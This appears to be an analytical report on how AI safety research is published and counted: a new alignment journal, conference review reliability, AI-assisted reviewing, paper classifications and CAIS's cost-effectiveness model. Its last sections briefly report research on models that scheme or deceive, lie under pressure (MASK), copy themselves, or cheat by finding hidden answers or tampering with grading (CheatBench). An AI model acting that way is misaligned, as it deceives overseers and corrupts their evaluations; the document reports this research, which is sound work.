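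A submission to the journal must make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. The editors reject benchmark papers without review, as well as evaluations that bring no conceptual advance and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. Hendrycks had hoped to win researchers over with measurable tasks, so the journal would turn away much of the work his roadmap called for. The conferences and the journal will mostly attract different papers. When a paper suits both, its authors have to choose, because the journal accepts a published conference paper only if it has been substantially extended, and adding the missing proofs isn't enough.

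The Alignment Journal also pays its reviewers. Its plans gave a range of roughly $500 to $2,000 a review and included a sample scale. The base pay is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and reviewers get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. On that scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper earns $600 if it's a week early, and an excellent one earns $1,200 if it's two weeks early. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording.

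The editors had tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered up to $500 a review, which came to about $850 a paper in total. They saw very little conflict over the abstracts. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The editors acknowledge that other academics may see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and that some government employees and foreign students can't accept them.

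Paying reviewers and matching them carefully to papers is a sensible answer to the complaint about reviewers. The journal only partly addresses Manheim's worry about isolation. Its senior editors include Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London, and it plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. But machine learning departments hire on the basis of conference papers. Until they give the journal some weight, a student who publishes there gets a better review but little career advantage.

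### How far reviewers agree

Even knowledgeable reviewers disagree, and NeurIPS has measured how much. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. That figure understates the disagreement, because most submissions are rejected and two committees that each reject most papers will agree on many of them by chance. A more useful measure is the share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected.

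The conference planned to accept 22.5% of papers, or about 37 of the 166. The 43 disagreements split almost evenly, so each committee accepted about 21 or 22 papers that the other rejected, which is about 58% of the planned 37. Critics of peer review usually quote this figure as 57%. If a committee had chosen papers at random, it would have rejected 77.5% of the other's acceptances, so review got only about a quarter of the way from random selection to perfect agreement. The committees accepted a few more papers than planned, 44 and 43, and with those counts the rejected share falls to about half.

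NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of its submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, so reviewers were reasonably good at recognising weak papers but poor at ranking strong ones.

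Authors can partly offset this inconsistency by resubmitting. If a good paper has an even chance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, three attempts give it a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted somewhere, though possibly after a delay of a year or more. Chance also averages out over a career, so ten acceptances are much better evidence about a researcher than one. The experiments measured inconsistency, whereas Hendrycks was concerned about prejudice. Inconsistency puts safety papers at no disadvantage if it affects all papers equally. Two committees could agree perfectly and both be unfair if reviewers marked safety papers down because of their topic.

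Hendrycks and Woodside knew how noisy conference review was and still preferred it to "trial by upvote". They have a good case, since forum voters choose what to read and can usually see who wrote it, while a conference reviewer has to assess an unfamiliar paper by an unnamed author. But one neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong found its public comments far better than waiting for a journal's private reviews. The Alignment Journal's editors say that, in their experience, a few forum pieces get deep scrutiny and most get no expert review. Nobody can say whether upvotes are more or less consistent than reviewers without an experiment like the NeurIPS one, in which two separate groups of readers vote on the same posts.

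On the EA Forum, defenders of academic publishing argued that researchers search databases such as Google Scholar, so most of the people who might build on a piece of work won't find it if it appears only on a forum. A critic replied that very little forum writing fits an existing academic field, and that authors who do publish are often disappointed by how few people engage with the paper. Both points are reasonable, and an author whose work fits an academic field can publish the paper and link to it from the forum.

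### What acceptance means in 2026

The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions a clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation to accept or reject. According to the Alignment Journal, whose editors studied such trials while planning their own tools, the reviews cost less than a dollar a paper and took under a day. Across 5,834 survey responses, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with one of the largest leads in detecting technical errors. Among reviewers, 46.6% thought the AI had caught problems people would struggle to catch, while 49.4% thought it had missed things people would notice. Only 13.8% changed their evaluation because of it.

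The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. Those judgements matter most for conceptual alignment work, and human reviewers from other specialities struggle with them too. Technical checking no longer requires a conference, since researchers can buy it cheaply before sharing a preprint or forum post. Acceptance in 2026 is decent evidence that a paper has no glaring errors, but even with AI reviewing, it is still not strong evidence that the paper is important.

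Conferences differ on how much AI use they allow in reviewing. In 2026, ICML asked authors and reviewers to choose between two policies. One banned language models from reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. About 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and about 30% the looser policy. Two papers at the same conference may therefore have gone through different kinds of review. In 2025, ICLR used an AI agent to check more than 20,000 reviews for vague or mistaken comments and send reviewers private suggestions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time.

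AI also writes papers, so a professional appearance is weaker evidence of the effort behind the work. The Alignment Journal lets authors use AI freely but holds them responsible for every claim. Its editors have found that text that is recognizably mostly AI-written tends to be poor, so they look more closely at papers that contain it. They are also building a tool to find checkable mistakes before a paper goes to reviewers.

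Writing up finished research as a conference submission now takes researchers less time, which weakens part of Byrnes's case against conference papers. The time saved doesn't address the objection he considered most serious, that researchers choose different problems at the start of a project because reviewers will like them better.

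## What happened to safety research at the conferences

### From 0.3% to 8.3%

Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. To get these figures, a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 main-conference papers since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems. The other classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

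| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over the period, which explains part of the rise in the number of safety papers but none of the rise in their share. The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. NeurIPS 2026 holds its workshops on 11–13 December, so its papers are not in the last row. ICLR and ICML alone accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025. The three have had similar shares, so adding NeurIPS will probably not change the percentage much.

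A title and abstract give a classifier little information, and the team conceded that the border between safety and reliability is fuzzy. A consistent error would barely affect the trend, because the same model judged every year, but a change in authors' vocabulary could distort it more. Someone who wrote "robustness" in 2019 might write "safety" or "alignment" for much the same work in 2026, and the classifier might count only the later paper. Some of the growth may therefore be relabelling. Even relabelling would be some progress toward legitimacy, because Hendrycks and Woodside considered those words toxic in 2022.

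The classifier counted 0.7% of 2021 papers as safety research, about a third of the 2% that Hendrycks found when he went through that year's NeurIPS papers by hand. He looked at one conference and the classifier pooled three, but most of the gap is probably due to different definitions of safety. Hendrycks's agenda includes calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, while the classifier would have put many such papers in a separate class for reliability. By the classifier's narrower definition, safety's share has risen more than twelvefold since 2021, to 8.3%. Comparing that figure with Hendrycks's 2% would wrongly suggest a fourfold rise. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety to exceed 30% of machine learning research, and 8.3% is still little more than a quarter of that. The share would presumably be higher by Hendrycks's own definition, but nobody has repeated his count.

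Other definitions of safety research give different estimates of its share. Georgetown University's research group counts work directly concerned with making AI systems perform as intended with few side effects, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*. The group found that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a broader definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy.

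Using a narrow definition of safety research, a compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, called Hendrycks's own papers "very borderline" because the compiler thought people would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. That test may suit a catalogue, but it can't measure Hendrycks's success, since he set out to attract people who would work on a safety problem because it interested them.

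A visitor to the conference may still see very little safety work. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, a first-time attendee who had just joined the research company Timaeus guessed that the main event had half a dozen safety posters, or 0.1% of the total. The classifier's figure of 6.1% would mean more than 300. The attendee warned that nobody could report accurately on such a large meeting, and may not have counted interpretability or jailbreaking as safety. The classification is much better evidence of how much safety research was presented. The attendee found safety research livelier at the workshops and side events, which the classification leaves out, along with preprints and rejected papers.

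Staff numbers at dedicated safety organisations grew more slowly. One estimate put them at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in September 2025. Technical staff doubled, while the yearly number of safety papers rose from 48 to 744. An academic in technical safety objected that the estimate leaves out the many safety researchers who don't belong to a safety organisation, and the estimator agreed. The underlying list also has at least one error, since it lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Neither problem comes close to explaining a fifteenfold rise in papers, so most of the new authors must have come from outside the dedicated safety organisations.

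### Outsiders, ChatGPT and money

In 2022, in addition to its workshop, CAIS ran a NeurIPS competition to detect trojans, the hidden backdoors described in Hendrycks's roadmap, and offered three robustness prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building*. In 2023 it helped organise social events on ML safety at ICML and NeurIPS, each with roughly 300 researchers. More than 125 teams entered a second trojan competition, according to the center's *AISN #28* (2023).

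The Center for AI Safety ran another NeurIPS workshop, on AI agent safety, in December 2024 and accepted 34 of 51 submissions. Its *AISN #45* (2024) also reports that more than 200 people attended that year's socials at ICML and ICLR. In 2025 the center co-hosted a panel on agent safety at NeurIPS with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for this December, or 22%, compared with 59% in 2022. Safety topics won places despite the much harder competition. The accepted workshops include "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", in its third edition, and others on language model security, interpretability and the verification of agents. The list doesn't include organisers, so it is unclear whether CAIS organised any of them.

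These efforts were steady but small. NeurIPS drew 29,000 people in 2025, so a social for 300 would reach about 1% of them.

The classification team also looked for links to the safety community by searching the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked every match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. The safety community produces far more papers than it used to, but about 84% of safety papers now come from people with no visible connection to it. The team thought it had missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change this result much.

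The figures would look much the same whether Hendrycks's strategy had worked perfectly or he had written nothing and researchers had turned to safety because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. He wanted safety research to spread beyond the field's founders to people who had never read a forum post, and the figures fit that goal. But ChatGPT also gave academics a famous system to experiment on, with rules it was supposed to follow, and companies needed to stop customers from breaking those rules. The classification includes 286 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards, both obvious topics once the public is using chatbots.

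The timing suggests that ChatGPT is the more likely cause. Safety's share rose slowly from 0.7% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped in 2024, when most accepted papers had been written after ChatGPT's release. But CAIS's socials, competitions and computing support also date from 2022 and 2023, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The explanations also overlap. ChatGPT gave researchers a reason to care about safety, but they still needed problems to work on, and Hendrycks and his colleagues had spent years preparing problems on which progress could be scored. CAIS says that a 2023 paper on attacks that bypassed the safety rules of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 created the field of automatic attacks on language models, which is a generous description of its own work. Still, Hendrycks expected topics to spread through striking technical results like this one,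 which others can copy and try to beat without needing an argument about extinction.

Some of the growth in safety research came from grants and company research, so it isn't clear how much credit conference workshops deserve. The classification found Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appeared in 10. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. But the Center for AI Safety helped initiate and advise a $20 million National Science Foundation fund for safety research, and grants largely decide what doctoral students study. That fund may have done more than conference socials to make safety a normal thesis topic.

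The most direct evidence of an effect comes from the computing cluster that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered free to safety researchers from February 2023. Of the laboratories that answered CAIS's survey, 70% said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. CAIS reports that the cluster had supported 109 papers by the end of 2024. The three conferences accepted 471 safety papers in 2023 and 2024, so the cluster supported under a quarter of them even if all 109 were accepted there. Recipients of free computing have some reason to praise it, but their claim is specific and believable. It is evidence that CAIS helped researchers who already wanted to do safety work, but it does little to show whether CAIS persuaded anyone to start.

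### CAIS's estimate of its own effect

CAIS did try to estimate how much its conference programmes changed what people worked on. In 2023 it published a model whose unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. For each participant the model calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

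where s is a weight for the person's role, a is ability, h is time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity, d is a discount for research done later, and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. A professor has a role weight of 10, a research scientist 1, and an engineer or current doctoral student 0.1. Relevance is relative to adversarial robustness, so trojan research, which CAIS considered ten times as relevant, scores 10. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

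In CAIS's introductory example of how small changes add up, a hypothetical $100,000 programme attracts 100 people whose research would otherwise have no relevance, and raises its relevance to 0.01 throughout a 60-year career. Each person contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60. In the full model, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. The workshop's estimated benefit falls from 5,200 QARYs to 360 once the model includes discounting, changing productivity and people leaving AI.

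| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Fund a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Fund a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

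The social does so well in the model because it cost about $15 a person, compared with $200 for the workshop. Spending more on a social soon stops bringing in more people, so CAIS didn't conclude that it should run only socials. In the model, the last $75,000 of the workshop's prizes, two-thirds of its budget, produced less than a third of its benefit.

Every total in the table depends on how much people changed their research afterwards. For the trojan competition, CAIS assumed that the average relevance of work by scientists, professors and doctoral students would rise from 5.05 to 5.15. It assumed similarly small shifts for the workshop and the social. Nearly all the estimated benefit comes from multiplying these shifts over hundreds of people and long careers.

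Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked where the estimates of these "conversions" came from. One of the model's builders replied that CAIS had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after, then weighted the answers by its own view of each topic's relevance. The builder called this "far from a perfect process" and hoped to survey participants in future. The builder argued that the ranking of programmes didn't depend much on conversions, because the estimated effects on research differed by a factor of about two, while costs per person differed by a factor of about twenty.

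Filan answered that CAIS had tested the ranking by changing every programme's conversion rate by the same amount, which naturally left the ranking unchanged. If workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, the ranking would change. He still had no sense of why the people CAIS asked believed what they did.

Filan was right, and the problem is worse for anyone who wants to know whether the strategy worked, because the model takes the effect on people's research as an input. The 360 QARYs therefore can't be evidence that there was an effect. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views of relevance could produce results more than a thousand times apart. It also described a better method, which is to compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part. Authors from the 2022 workshop have had four years to publish, so somebody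 could use this method to compare their later papers with those of authors from other workshops at the same conference.

### Drift

Hendrycks and Woodside had counted on researchers and funders worried about existential risk to keep safety research from drifting away from its original goal. They thought drift was most likely among people who cared less about that goal, but that even researchers who did care might start pursuing substitute goals. Watching for drift was easier when the safety community contributed to more than half of the papers than it is now.

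Interpretability is the largest topic in the classification, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Together with red-teaming and safeguards, these three topics make up 81% of the total. Only 34 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, where a model hides what it is doing. Nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it.

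The topics closest to the fears that started the field are therefore rare at its main conferences. This doesn't prove drift, because each paper received only one topic, so a method for finding deception inside a network might count as interpretability, and much of the work on control and model organisms appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts. Some of the newer subjects also had almost no papers in the early years. UK AISI took ten papers to NeurIPS in 2025, and its work there included a test of the skills a model would need to copy itself and a game that measures how well models deceive in pursuit of long-term goals. Alignment training raises a different concern because it often increases a model's general capabilities, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to avoid.

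The classification doesn't show how much of this work bears on existential risk. The team wanted to score papers on this, but found that language models judged it poorly and that even people's judgements could contradict one another. The team still concluded that future efforts should improve the quality and relevance of safety research rather than simply add more papers and researchers.

Two years earlier, CAIS had reached a harsher verdict on part of the field. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, found that scores on most language model benchmarks, including many safety benchmarks, closely followed a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. On such a benchmark, a larger model will score better even if nobody does any safety research. A company can then present general capability gains as progress on safety, and a researcher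 can publish a safety paper whose method only makes the model more capable. The properties these benchmarks measure still matter, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in that respect, but safety specialists may be contributing little to improving them.

NeurIPS accepted the paper, even though it criticized the kind of work the conference had been publishing. The criticism was also awkward for Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, because his plan relied on measurable tasks to draw people in. If the scores on those tasks measure the wrong thing, a large and competitive field will pursue it faster.

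Later benchmarks suggest that the fault can be fixed. MASK, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and collaborators released in March 2025, establishes what a model believes, then tests whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and many leading models that did well on older truthfulness tests lied readily. Simple interventions on a model's internal workings improved its honesty. In September 2026, CAIS released CheatBench, which gives AI agents hard assignments and chances to cheat, such as by finding hidden answers or tampering with the grading.

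Measurement is also weak outside safety research. Researchers, including staff at UK AISI, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found that popular ones often don't reliably measure what they are meant to.
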